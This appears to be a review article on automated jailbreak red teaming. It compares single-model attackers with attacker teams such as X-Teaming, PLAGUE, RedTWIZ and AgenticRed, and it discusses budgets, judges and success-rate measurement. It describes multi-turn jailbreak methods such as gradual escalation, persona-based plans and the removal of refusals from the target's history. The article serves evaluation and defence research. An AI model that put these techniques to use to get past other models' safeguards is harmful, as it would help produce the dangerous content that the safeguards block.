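# Teams of AI attackers versus single attackers in adversarial testing of language models

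## What are attacker teams and single attackers?

Adversarial testing, also known as red teaming, means attacking a language model to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. People used to write most of the attacks by hand, but that is slow and doesn't cover the range of things models now do, so testers increasingly use other language models to attack. Some testers use a single attacking model, while others use several, with one planning the attack, another writing it and another scoring the result. It is hard to tell which approach works better because papers differ on what counts as one attacker and what counts as several.

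### The target, the goal and the attack

The target is the model under attack. It can be a chatbot that only produces text or an agent, which is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a browser or a customer database and observing the results. Every test has a goal, which is one specific thing the target should not do, such as helping to build a phishing website.

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets the target to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker plants hostile instructions in material, such as a web page or email, that an agent reads while doing another task. The person using the agent may not notice. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that the OWASP Foundation, a software-security organisation, puts prompt injection first in its list of risks for applications built on language models.

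Papers differ in how they use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection". *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists prompt injection as one strategy for jailbreaking. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by where the hostile text enters. In "direct misuse", the attacker gives the target a malicious instruction, while in indirect prompt injection the instruction is in an outside resource. This classification is more useful for agents because it separates attacks by the user from attacks by a third party.

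A test also needs a judge to decide whether the attack worked. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for phrases of refusal, or another language model. When the target is an agent, a more reliable check is possible. Kang and colleagues ran their tests in simulated workplaces, where the judge inspects the state of the environment afterwards. The attack succeeds only if the target completes the malicious task, so alarming text alone doesn't count.

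### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals for which the judge counts at least one success. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and the judge marks 60 of the 1,000 attempts as successes, spread across 40 goals. The ASR is 40%, although only 6% of the attempts worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) consider the term "attack success rate" misleading for this reason.

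The ASR depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 2%, the same attack has an ASR of 2% with one attempt and 84% with 90. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published paper that compared methods with different numbers of attempts. The paper reported an ASR of 89% for its own method on the Llama 2 13B chat model, against 31% for an older method, GCG. But its own method drew 392 responses per goal and needed only one to succeed, while GCG got a single response. Over 392 draws, even a 1% chance per draw gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

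The same researchers then tried simply repeating requests without disguising them. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and sampled 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak method in the earlier study had reached 88% with about as many tries, though with a different judge. The repetition result was high partly because many of the requests were hardly harmful (one asked how the subscription model of adult websites works), and the earlier study had already recorded a 31% success rate on this model from asking once. Still, an attacker team that makes 50 attempts should have to beat 50 plain repetitions before its success is attributed to teamwork.

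Judges also make mistakes, which affect the measured ASR. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per goal, the expected ASR is then TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets. Half of the attacks succeed on each target, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured ASR is 60% for one target and 46% for the other, because the judge's errors are mostly false positives on the first and mostly missed successes on the second.

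### The attack loop and the judge inside it

Most automated attacks run the same loop. The attacker makes an attempt, the target responds, the judge scores the response, and if the score is too low the attacker revises and tries again, until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. The budget limits the attempts, turns, tokens or money the attacker may use on one goal. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop for jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation. The attack succeeds if the judge's score reaches a threshold τ at some turn t ≤ N, where N is the turn budget. The attacker in this formalism may be a person, a fixed template, one language model or a group of them.

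An early and influential version is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), from October 2023. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, present it as a contest between two models, an attacker and a target. Their main attacker is Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. It keeps the full history of its attempts, the target's replies and the scores, and writes a short assessment of what to improve with each new attempt. The target sees each attempt without any history. PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel with at most three attempts in each, so it uses at most 90 queries per goal. On a set of 100 harmful behaviours, it reached an ASR of 88% against Vicuna-13B and 48% against GPT-4, but never succeeded against Claude 2.

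In addition to the attacker and the target, a separate model, Llama Guard, decides whether each response counts as a jailbreak, and the attacker receives the verdict. To choose this judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 prompts and responses, then compared six candidates with the experts' majority vote. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but it counted 16% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard because it made this mistake on only 7% of the failed attacks, even though it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks.

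*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) two months after PAIR and gave the judge a larger role. In each of up to ten rounds, the attacker writes four variations of every surviving attempt. The judge, an evaluator model, discards the variations that have drifted off topic. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers and keeps the ten best attempts for the next round. With Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator, TAP jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo on 84% of 50 goals, using 22.5 queries on average. With the same two models, PAIR succeeded on 44%, using 47.1 queries on average. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per round and no pruning.

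Mehrotra and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove or swap one component to measure what it contributes. They used the same attacking model in every run. Without branching, the ASR fell to 48%, even though they repeated the whole attack 40 times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. Without the off-topic filter, the ASR fell only to 72%, but the number of queries more than doubled. Changing the evaluator had the largest effect. When GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced GPT-4 in that role, the ASR dropped from 84% to 4%, because the weaker evaluator often wrongly classified responses as jailbreaks, which ended the attack after about four queries.

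### One locus of reasoning

Even PAIR has a second model helping the attacker, so the number of models is a poor test of whether an attacker is single. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test, though it studies general agent tasks rather than attacks. It defines a single-agent system by its "solitary reasoning locus", meaning that one model instance does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop. A system that uses tools or criticizes its own work still counts as single-agent; in self-criticism, the critique and the next action draw on the same memory.

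In adversarial testing, a single attacker is one model working in one continuous loop with one shared memory, even if it plans and criticises itself. An attacker team is two or more sessions that divide an attack and pass messages or scores to each other. A session is one running conversation with a model and has its own context, which is the text the model works from when it writes its next reply. *X-Teaming* (2025), a jailbreaking system with a planner, an attacker, a verifier and a prompt optimizer, is a clear example of a team.

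The practical difference between a single attacker and a team is who has which information. A single attacker has one memory, so each step can draw on everything that came before. A team's sessions have to condense their history into messages to each other, which loses detail. Kim and colleagues call this loss a "coordination tax". But the team's sessions can explore in different directions.

PAIR is a little hard to classify, but it is reasonable to treat each of its conversations as a single attacker with an outside judge, because the same model does all the planning, criticism and writing. Any test needs a judge to measure success, so a judge that only returns a verdict doesn't turn a single attacker into a team. TAP is a borderline case because its evaluator takes part in the attack, deciding which attempts reach the target and which lines of attack continue.

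Attacks by teams are different from attacks on multi-agent systems. In attacks on multi-agent systems, which *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the target is a group of agents, and the attacker tampers with their messages or impersonates a member. The terms are easy to confuse. For example, *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026) uses "communication-level red-teaming" to mean manipulating the messages inside a target system, not attacking as a team.

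### From one context to many agents

Most real systems fall between the plain single attacker and the full team, and it helps to order them by how separate their parts are.

The design closest to a single attacker is one model that plays several roles in one context. The attacker in *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) develops a strategy and then writes the attack prompt in the same output, so both steps share the same context. Planning did not improve results when the researchers only asked for it in the instructions, but it did after they fine-tuned the model on examples of planning.

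A larger step is to run the same model in separate sessions, so that its abilities stay the same and only the contents of each context differ. Kang and colleagues used one model as the target, as the critic that diagnoses why an attempt failed, and as the proposer that writes the next attempt. The overall attack success rate ranged from 46.2% to 63.2%, depending on which sessions did the critic's and proposer's jobs.

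*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) makes a serious argument that this step should make no difference. It covers homogeneous teams, whose members all run on the same underlying model. On seven benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, question answering, planning and other tasks, one model playing all the roles in turn in a single conversation matched such teams at lower cost. The paper also sketches a proof that the single conversation and the team produce the same distribution of transcripts if tools behave deterministically, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history, and the model's sampling is deterministic or shares its randomness.

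This proof assumes that every role works from the same full history, which attacker teams often withhold on purpose. A proposer that receives only a critic's diagnosis conditions on different text from one that has the entire failed attempt in its context, so the equivalence no longer holds. The result therefore counts against teams whose members all see the full history, but provides little evidence about teams built on restricted information. None of the seven benchmarks involved a task that a model might refuse.

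The next kind of team uses different models in different roles, and Xu and colleagues call these teams heterogeneous. The models are often versions of the same base model. *LRAgent* (2026) describes the common practice of fine-tuning one base model separately for each role. Heterogeneous teams add another possible explanation for success, because a stronger model in one role can improve the whole team's result. TAP's evaluator is a clear example of this concern.

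Many agents running in parallel are at the far end, where it matters whether they communicate. PAIR's 30 conversations don't communicate, so they amount to 30 single attackers, each making a short attack. Li and colleagues classify an attack as branching only when information from several lines of attack guides later decisions, so a batch of independent candidates doesn't qualify. Kim and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by how the agents are connected. Independent agents work alone, and their outputs are pooled at the end. Centralised agents report to an orchestrator, a model or program that assigns work and collects results. Decentralised agents exchange messages directly, and hybrid systems combine an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. Li and colleagues also describe attacks that split a harmful goal across isolated sessions with the target and recombine the answers outside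 them, so no single session contains the whole goal.

### What a "multi-agent" gain can consist of

This order matters because each step along it can change something other than teamwork. A paper that reports a gain from a "multi-agent" attack may have changed the number of contexts, the models, the number of attempts or the judge, and quite possibly several at once. Kim and colleagues make the same complaint about agent research in general, where earlier comparisons gave competing systems different prompts, tools and computing budgets. For jailbreaks, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that budgets and judges alone substantially change which attack ranks first.

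Even a well-known method can score differently from one paper to another. PAIR's ASR against GPT-4 is 48% in the paper by Chao and colleagues and 60% in the paper by Mehrotra and colleagues, who used a different version of GPT-4 and different goals, attacking model and judge. A new attacker team with an ASR of 55% would look better than PAIR if compared with the first figure and worse if compared with the second. To attribute a difference in ASR to the division of labour, researchers have to keep the models, the attempts and the judge the same and vary only which session does what.

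## How does a jailbreaking team work?

The team in *X-Teaming* is a useful example because the paper gives its whole control flow as pseudocode. The team attacks chatbots over several turns, starting from a harmless topic and moving step by step towards the harmful goal. GPT-4o serves as the planner and the verifier (the paper's name for the judge). Qwen-2.5-32B, a smaller open model, serves as the attacker and the prompt optimizer, which rewrites messages after a setback.

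### From plan to conversation

Before any message reaches the target, the planner receives the goal and writes 50 plans in five sets of ten. It receives the previous set before writing each new one, so that it doesn't repeat itself. Each plan contains a persona for the attacker, a context that gives the persona a reason to ask, a general approach and an outline of the conversation. The program then picks ten plans at random and runs each one in its own conversation with the target, of up to seven turns.

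In each turn, the attacker reads the current step of the plan, the conversation so far and the earlier scores, then writes the next message. The target replies. The verifier scores the reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful goal) and writes down its reason. A 5 ends the conversation as a success. Otherwise, the program compares the score with the previous step's, and if the score has stayed the same or risen, the attacker moves to the next step.

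When the score falls, the program calls the prompt optimizer, which uses TextGrad, a method that improves text through written criticism. A model describes how the message should change, given the score and the verifier's reason for it, and then rewrites the message. The target answers the new version and the verifier scores it again. The program repeats this until the score returns to the previous step's level. If four retries fail, it keeps the best-scoring attempt and moves on. Each retry uses one of the seven turns.

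If the plan runs out while turns remain, the planner reads the conversation and adds more steps. It can change the approach, but it keeps the persona, the context and the earlier steps.

In an invented example, the plan has four steps and the conversation can last seven turns, which the verifier scores 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The first score counts as progress because there is nothing to compare it with, and the second is higher, so the attacker moves on to step three. That step scores 2, so the optimizer rewrites the message. The retry scores 3, which matches step two, so the attacker moves on to step four, which scores 4. The plan is now finished with two turns left, so the planner adds two steps. They score 4 and 5, and the attack succeeds on the last turn. If the last score had been 4, the conversation would have failed and the program would have started the next plan in a fresh conversation.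 Each retry uses a turn, so if the optimizer had failed on step three every time, that step would have taken up turns three to seven.

### Who decides what happens next

The agents in *X-Teaming* never discuss anything, although the paper describes them as collaborative and *OpenRT* (2026), a framework that collects 37 attack methods, lists the method among those that use multi-agent coordination. The agents share the conversation history, the scores and the verifier's written reasons, and a fixed program decides who acts next by comparing two numbers. The attacker can't ask for a different plan, and the planner can't dispute a score. In the terms of Kim and colleagues, this is a centralised system whose orchestrator is an ordinary program. The written reasons matter most to the optimizer, because a score alone would show that a message had failed but not why.

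The sharing also stops at the end of each conversation. The planner writes all 50 plans in advance and each starts with an empty history, so failures under one plan can't be used to improve the next. X-Teaming's ten conversations are separate attacks on the same goal, like PAIR's 30, but a small team carries out each one.

Because the roles follow fixed rules, other software can run them. *AJAR* (2026) offers the logic of X-Teaming and two other multi-turn attacks as services that an agent-testing program can call. Unlike X-Teaming's own script, that program also controls the target's tools and environment.

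### What X-Teaming achieved

The researchers tested X-Teaming on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, against models that were current in early 2025. They mainly compared it with ActorAttack, an earlier multi-turn attack that builds its conversations around people and things connected to the harmful goal.

| Target | ActorAttack, ASR | X-Teaming, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 94.3% |
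| DeepSeek V3 | 68.6% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5% | 67.9% (larger budget) |

The advantage is very large on Gemini and DeepSeek and absent on Llama 3 70B. The Claude figure reflects a larger attack budget. X-Teaming normally uses up to ten plans of seven turns, or 70 messages per goal, but for the Claude models the researchers raised the limit to 50 plans of ten turns, or 500 messages. A success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 11 plans on average, compared with 1.6 against GPT-4o. The same larger budget produced an ASR of 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures do not show how X-Teaming compares with other attacks under equal budgets and judges.

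GPT-4o's score both guided the attack and determined whether it had succeeded. In the GPT-4o row of the table, GPT-4o was the planner, judge and target. *X-Teaming* checks the judge's verdicts against those of HarmBench's classifier, and the two agreed 84.5% of the time. That agreement is reasonable, but there is enough disagreement that a gap of a point or two between methods means little.

The prompt optimizer seems to raise the attack success rate (ASR). The researchers varied its number of retries against a Llama 3 8B model that already had safety training for multi-turn attacks. The ASR was 70.7% without the optimizer, 92.7% with one retry, 97.6% with two, and 90.2% with three or four. These figures are all multiples of 1/41, so the validation set probably had 41 goals. The decline after two retries is then only three goals and could easily be noise, while the first retry gained nine.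 The optimizer's retries count towards the same seven turns, so the improvement didn't come from sending more messages.

The conversation's length mattered even more. With the optimizer switched off, the ASR rose from 19.5% with two turns to 92.7% with eight, then fell to 87.8% with ten. The researchers suggest that both models lose track in very long conversations, but the drop is again a difference of only two goals.

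These ablations remove a job from the attack entirely, so they don't test whether a separate session has to do it. The optimizer runs on the same model as the attacker, and a single attacker could also read the verifier's reason and rewrite its own message, as PAIR's attacker does. The optimizer result is therefore good evidence that revising messages after a setback helps, but it provides little evidence about whether teamwork helps.

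### Turning the attacks into training data

A system that automates successful attacks can also produce material for defence. The researchers ran the same pipeline on 10,000 harmful requests from 13 categories, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 as targets. Wherever an attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful answer with a refusal that explains the problem. The result is XGuard-Train, a set of 30,695 conversations with about five turns each.

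The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general training data mixed with about 14,000 of these conversations from XGuard-Train. For comparison, they trained one version on the general data alone and another on the general data plus SafeMTData, an earlier and much smaller set from the makers of ActorAttack. The text of *X-Teaming* reports that the attack success rate falls from 80.5% with general data alone to 49.1% with SafeMTData and 22.6% with XGuard-Train. A table in the paper gives rates of 93.7% and 52.2%, respectively, for the two safety-trained versions under the larger attack budget. This probably means that the XGuard-Train model resists about three quarters of the goals when the attacker has the standard budget and fewer than half when it has the larger one.

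The protection also depends partly on the attack, and each data set protected best against the attack method used to create it. Against ActorAttack, the ASR was 8.9% for the model trained on SafeMTData, 18.9% for the one trained on XGuard-Train, and 44.0% with neither. On Jailbreak Trigger, a test of single-message attacks, Llama trained on XGuard-Train gave harmful answers 18% of the time, up from 10%, though a Qwen model with the same training improved. General ability hardly changed in Llama, while Qwen lost some accuracy on school mathematics problems.

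### Remembering earlier attacks

X-Teaming starts each goal from scratch. *PLAGUE* (Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar, 2026) adds a library of strategies that have already worked, which the attack draws on before each new goal.

DeepSeek-R1 does both the planning and the attacking. A Qwen3 model scores the replies out of ten for compliance, practicality, detail and relevance, and a small Llama model summarises the older parts of the conversation so that the attacker's context doesn't overflow. The attack has three phases:

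1. The planner looks up strategies that succeeded on similar goals and writes a short plan with up to two of them as examples.
2. The primer works through every step of the plan except the last, to build up a favourable context.
3. The finisher goes for the goal itself and keeps trying until a reply scores above 8 or the budget of six messages runs out.

If the attack succeeds, its strategy enters the library along with the goal. The program measures how similar two goals are by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists.

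As in X-Teaming, fixed thresholds decide which agent acts next, but the two systems differ in what each agent's history contains. When a reply in the primer phase scores below 7, the program deletes the exchange from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, along with the scorer's feedback. This step, which Bhuiya and colleagues call backtracking, lets the attacker learn from a refusal that is no longer in the target's history.

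Bhuiya and colleagues report a headline success rate of 81.4% against OpenAI's o3. This figure averages graded scores for how convincing and specific the answers were, so it isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense. With a yes-or-no verdict, the attack succeeded on 66.2% of goals, counting the better of two runs. GOAT, an attack in which one model picks from a fixed list of strategies at every turn, scored well below that, at 44.5%.

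GOAT also served as the starting point for the ablations. The researchers used it as the finisher and added PLAGUE's other parts one at a time. The yes-or-no success rates were:

| Configuration | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT alone | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| with backtracking | 47.0% | 24.8% |
| and written feedback to the attacker | 59.0% | 25.7% |
| and a planner | 58.2% | 31.0% |
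| and the library of past successes | 66.2% | 31.8% |

Different parts of the team accounted for the gain on different models. On o3, almost all of it came from written feedback and the library, and the planner contributed nothing. On Opus 4.1, backtracking helped most, the planner helped somewhat, and the library hardly helped at all. This may be because the library stores only successes, so it fills slowly when attacks rarely succeed. The measured contributions also depend on the order in which the parts were added, and the planner might look more useful if it were added before the feedback.

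The largest improvement on Opus 4.1 came from replacing PLAGUE's finisher, GOAT, with Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually. With Crescendo, PLAGUE succeeded on 46.7% of goals. Crescendo alone succeeded on 35.2%, more than the full PLAGUE team did with GOAT, so a team with a poorly chosen finisher can do worse than a single attack.

This experiment comes closer than X-Teaming's to comparing a single attacker with a team, because it starts with one attacking model and adds roles. But Bhuiya and colleagues ran GOAT without its attack history to save money, after finding that the history made little difference, so their baseline is not quite a single attacker with one continuous memory. The library also makes the success rate harder to interpret. Each success can help with later goals, so the rate depends partly on the number and order of earlier goals.

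### Allocating attempts among strategies

In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest in which some teams defended coding assistants and others attacked them. The system had seven attack strategies and a limited number of conversations with each defender. Its planner chose which strategy to use next, rather than writing plans.

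They treated this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to try every machine to learn which pays best, but each try on a bad machine is a waste. The planner is therefore a short algorithm and involves no language model. The version that the team used in the tournaments, called UCB, picks the strategy i with the highest value of

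μᵢ + c·√(ln n / nᵢ)

where μᵢ is the strategy's success rate so far, nᵢ is how often the planner has used it, n is the total number of attempts and c is a constant, here 2. The second term is a bonus for strategies with few tries. After 200 attempts it is 0.87 for a strategy with 28 tries and 0.46 for one with 100, so the planner keeps coming back to the ones it has neglected.

A second layer then chooses the kind of harm to ask for, such as phishing or ransomware. The parts share only the judges' verdicts, so no attack strategy has access to another's conversations.

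To test the planner, Horal and colleagues first spread 200 conversations evenly over the strategies and then let different algorithms allocate another 200. Success rates here are shares of conversations, not of goals. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, continued even rotation succeeded 29.0% of the time, UCB 65.5% and Thompson sampling, another bandit algorithm, 70.5%. The gain was much smaller against the other two targets, where UCB raised the rate from 78% to 84% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 80% to 87.5% on Amazon Nova Pro. On Llama, six of the seven strategies already succeeded at least 79% of the time, so a poor choice of strategy made little difference.

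This pattern is to be expected, because an allocator can't make any strategy stronger. At best it finds the strongest one in the suite and uses it more, so it helps more when the strategies differ more in how well they work against a given target. The second layer helped even less, with the best algorithm reaching 87.5% compared with 84% for even rotation.

To judge attacks involving malicious code, the team used a fine-tuned Llama model. It was right in 88% of the cases it flagged as successful, but it missed a quarter of the real successes. An alternative judge caught 94% of the real successes, but a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms. The team chose the judge with fewer false alarms because a false alarm leads the planner to pursue a strategy that doesn't work.

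One of the seven strategies, MRT-Ferret, uses a small team of models. It keeps a grid of attacks sorted by kind of harm and style. One model rewrites an attack from the grid, a target answers, and a scorer decides whether the new version should replace the old one. *Reward-based Multi-turn LLM Jailbreak* (Soares, 2025) describes the method in more detail. Horal and colleagues tried different models in these roles. Replacing the rewriter, Mistral 7B, with the much larger DeepSeek V3, with nothing else changed, raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 from 33.5% to 50.7%. Better scorers raised it by six to seven points on the same target, but one of the same swaps made the attack less successful on Nova Pro.

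The tournament results are poor evidence about the planner's effect. RedTWIZ's success rate rose from 27.8% in the first tournament to 34.9% in the second, when the team introduced the planner, but the team also introduced three more strategies then. In the third tournament, the success rate fell to 12.3%, even with the second planning layer, because the defenders had become more resistant.

### Searching for the workflow

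People designed the division of labour in all of these systems. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) leaves it to a model. GPT-5, the "meta agent", writes complete attack workflows as code that specifies which models to call, in what order and with what feedback. It writes three candidates in each of ten generations. The system tests them on 16 goals, runs the one with the highest ASR on 50, and adds that workflow and its ASR to an archive. GPT-5 reads the archive before it writes the next generation. The workflows also share a memory of failed and successful prompts.

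The best workflows reached 96% on Llama 2 7B, 98% on Llama 3 8B and 100% on Qwen3 8B. They also worked on much stronger models that they had never met during the search:

| Target | X-Teaming, ASR | AgenticRed, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.5% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.5% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9% | 60% |

Yuan and colleagues took the X-Teaming figures from *OpenRT* and didn't rerun the attack, so the table doesn't hold the budget constant. AgenticRed's budget is large, and the workflow behind these results needed about 324 queries per success on average across seven models. Another workflow from the same search needed about 49, but its average ASR was 70% instead of 85%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the first workflow's ASR was only four points higher (48% against 44%), and it used 736 queries per success instead of 53.

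The ablations mostly show how much the search depends on how people set it up. With one candidate per generation instead of three, the best score was 6% lower. Without the stronger of the two human-designed systems in the starting archive, progress stopped after the second generation. With DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5 as the meta agent, the search barely improved on its starting point. An early attempt without access to the target's replies or the judge's scores produced workflows that succeeded at most 2% of the time, though it used the much weaker GPT-3.5 as the meta agent.

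The highest-scoring workflow involves surprisingly little teamwork. It starts from known jailbreak ideas, keeps the prompts that score best, recombines and alters them at random, and tries again. Ordinary code does much of the work that X-Teaming gives to a planner and an optimizer. The search explored only a small part of the possible designs, so this result doesn't show that elaborate teams are unnecessary. Against Llama 2 7B, GPT-5 used attack templates and this kind of recombination in all ten generations, and a technique for suppressing refusals in eight. Yuan and colleagues attribute the repetition to the meta agent's training on existing red-teaming research.

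## Do teams still win when budgets and judges are equal?

The teams described so far each had their own budget, judge and attacking models, so their published success rates can't be compared directly. Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench, released in May 2026, to remove these differences for jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation. When they gave five attacks the same budget and judges, X-Teaming, the only clear team among them, came first on one target and second to Crescendo on the other three. Crescendo uses a single model for all the planning and writing. This is a much weaker result for teams than X-Teaming's own paper suggests, although it isn't quite a comparison between one agent and several.

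### Five attacks in one framework

MT-JailBench splits every attack into five modules. The strategy sets the general approach, such as a persona or a series of topics. Prompt generation writes the messages, the evaluation function (the judge) scores the replies, and refinement rewrites messages that failed. Flow control determines whether the attack continues, retries, starts again or stops. Researchers can replace one module without changing the others.

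| Attack | Strategy | When it writes its messages | When it retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Fixed | During the conversation | The target refuses |
| Chain of Attack | Fixed | In advance | The replies stop moving towards the goal |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Fixed | In advance | The target refuses |
| ActorBreaker | New for each goal | In advance | The target refuses |
| X-Teaming | New for each goal | During the conversation | The score doesn't improve |

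Chain of Attack measures how close each reply's meaning is to the goal. Foot-in-the-Door starts with a harmless version of the request and works up through intermediate versions. ActorBreaker, like ActorAttack, approaches the goal through people or things connected to it.

Zhang and colleagues tested all five attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote and refined the messages in every attack, so no attack could win just because a better model wrote its messages. GPT-4o did all the judging.

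### How Crescendo works

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo. The attacker opens with a harmless question related to the goal, then asks for a little more each time. It refers to what the target has just written and avoids stating the goal.

They showed why this matters with a mild example, getting Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated the chance of compliance from the first word of the reply. The second of three requests had a 36.2% chance on its own and a 99.99% chance after the first request. The third had a 99.9% chance when it referred back to the previous reply without mentioning the swear word, and less than 1% when it mentioned the word.

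In the automated version, the attacker is GPT-4, which starts with a description of the method and some examples of successful attacks. Before each message, it receives the target's latest reply, its own earlier questions, its summaries of earlier replies and the judge's scores.

GPT-4 also fills three judging roles. The first judge decides whether the reply achieves the goal. The second checks the first one's reasoning, because a safety-trained judge sometimes marks a harmful reply as a failure even after finding that it fulfils the task. The third detects refusals. After a refusal, the program backtracks by removing the question from the target's history only, as PLAGUE later did.

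Crescendo is close to a single attacker, because one model with one running record plans, writes and reacts. But its judges also influence the attack. Their scores guide the next message, and a refusal verdict changes the target's conversation history. The simpler version in MT-JailBench uses the same five-point judge as X-Teaming and retries only when a reply gets the lowest score.

### What a larger budget buys

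MT-JailBench measures the budget in interactions, meaning exchanges with the target. In the limited setting, each attack gets at most 10 interactions and three retries per turn, and can't restart. In the abundant setting, each attack gets up to 50 interactions and more of its own search features, such as ten different plans for X-Teaming. Conversations have at most five turns in both settings.

The smaller budget hurt some attacks much more than others. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, X-Teaming from 56.6% to 31.8% and ActorBreaker from 35.2% to 15.1%. Crescendo barely changed, at 24.1% with the large budget and 24.8% with the small one. Foot-in-the-Door lost at most 7.5 points on any target.

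Zhang and colleagues later ran Crescendo and X-Teaming with 20 interactions and no restarts, using the same attacking model and five-point judge. Together, the experiments give success rates at three budgets:

| Target | Crescendo, 10 | Crescendo, 20 | Crescendo, 50 | X-Teaming, 10 | X-Teaming, 20 | X-Teaming, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 78.6% | 74.2% | 71.7% | 81.8% | 87.9% |
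| GPT-5 | 24.8% | 25.2% | 24.1% | 31.8% | 32.7% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 68.6% | 72.3% | 69.2% | 74.2% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.9% | 57.9% | 61.0% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 76.6% |

On GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B, doubling X-Teaming's budget from 10 to 20 interactions hardly helped. Almost all of the gain came at 50, when X-Teaming could abandon a failed conversation and start again with a new plan.

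In its abundant setting, Crescendo was allowed ten retries per turn instead of three, but it could not restart the attack. If the target answers every message evasively without refusing, Crescendo finishes after five messages and leaves 45 unused. Russinovich and colleagues had given it ten independent runs per goal. On GPT-4, 56.2% of their runs succeeded, but at least one run succeeded for 98% of the goals. Crescendo's flat results in MT-JailBench are therefore partly due to the settings, and X-Teaming's lead at 50 interactions may come from restarting rather than from planning. When Zhang and colleagues let both attacks' generators run repeatedly, the two attacks reached comparable success rates.

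The limited setting may be unfair in the other direction. MT-JailBench's version of X-Teaming advances only when a score beats the best so far, whereas the original also advances when the score stays the same. If every reply scores 2, X-Teaming spends one of its ten interactions on the first turn, four on the second and four on the third. With only one left for the fourth turn, the conversation ends before the last planned step, where the harmful request is most likely to come. Crescendo would get through all five turns in five interactions. This problem arises only at the smallest budget, because twenty interactions are enough for five turns with three retries each.

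Changing the budget can also reverse the ranking of attacks that involve no team. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B using 50 harmful requests. The first repeatedly rewrites the request, and it succeeded on 64% of requests with five separate searches. The second, DeepInception, uses a fixed science-fiction template, and it succeeded on 32% with one reply per request. When they cut the rewriting attack to one search and gave DeepInception five replies, the rewriting attack dropped to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. This changed both the number of replies and the number of starting points, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

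### What a stricter judge removes

The five attacks came with different judges, some much more lenient than others. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescored the results and counted a success only if three judges agreed. Two are yes-or-no judges, one adapted from Chain of Attack and the other from Foot-in-the-Door, and the third is the five-point judge.

On GPT-4o with the large budget, Chain of Attack fell from 92.5% to 49.1%, which moved it from first place to third. Foot-in-the-Door fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, X-Teaming from 87.9% to 72.6%, and Crescendo from 74.2% to 64.8%.

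The results for Foot-in-the-Door and Chain of Attack probably understate slightly how well these attacks work. An attack stops when its own judge rates it a success, so a lenient judge can end a conversation that might have gone on to succeed by the stricter standard. This doesn't affect the comparison between Crescendo and X-Teaming, which share a judge.

X-Teaming still beat Crescendo on all four targets after the rescoring, including by 37.7% to 19.0% on GPT-5. It lost its general lead only when the budget also shrank.

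### How judge errors add up

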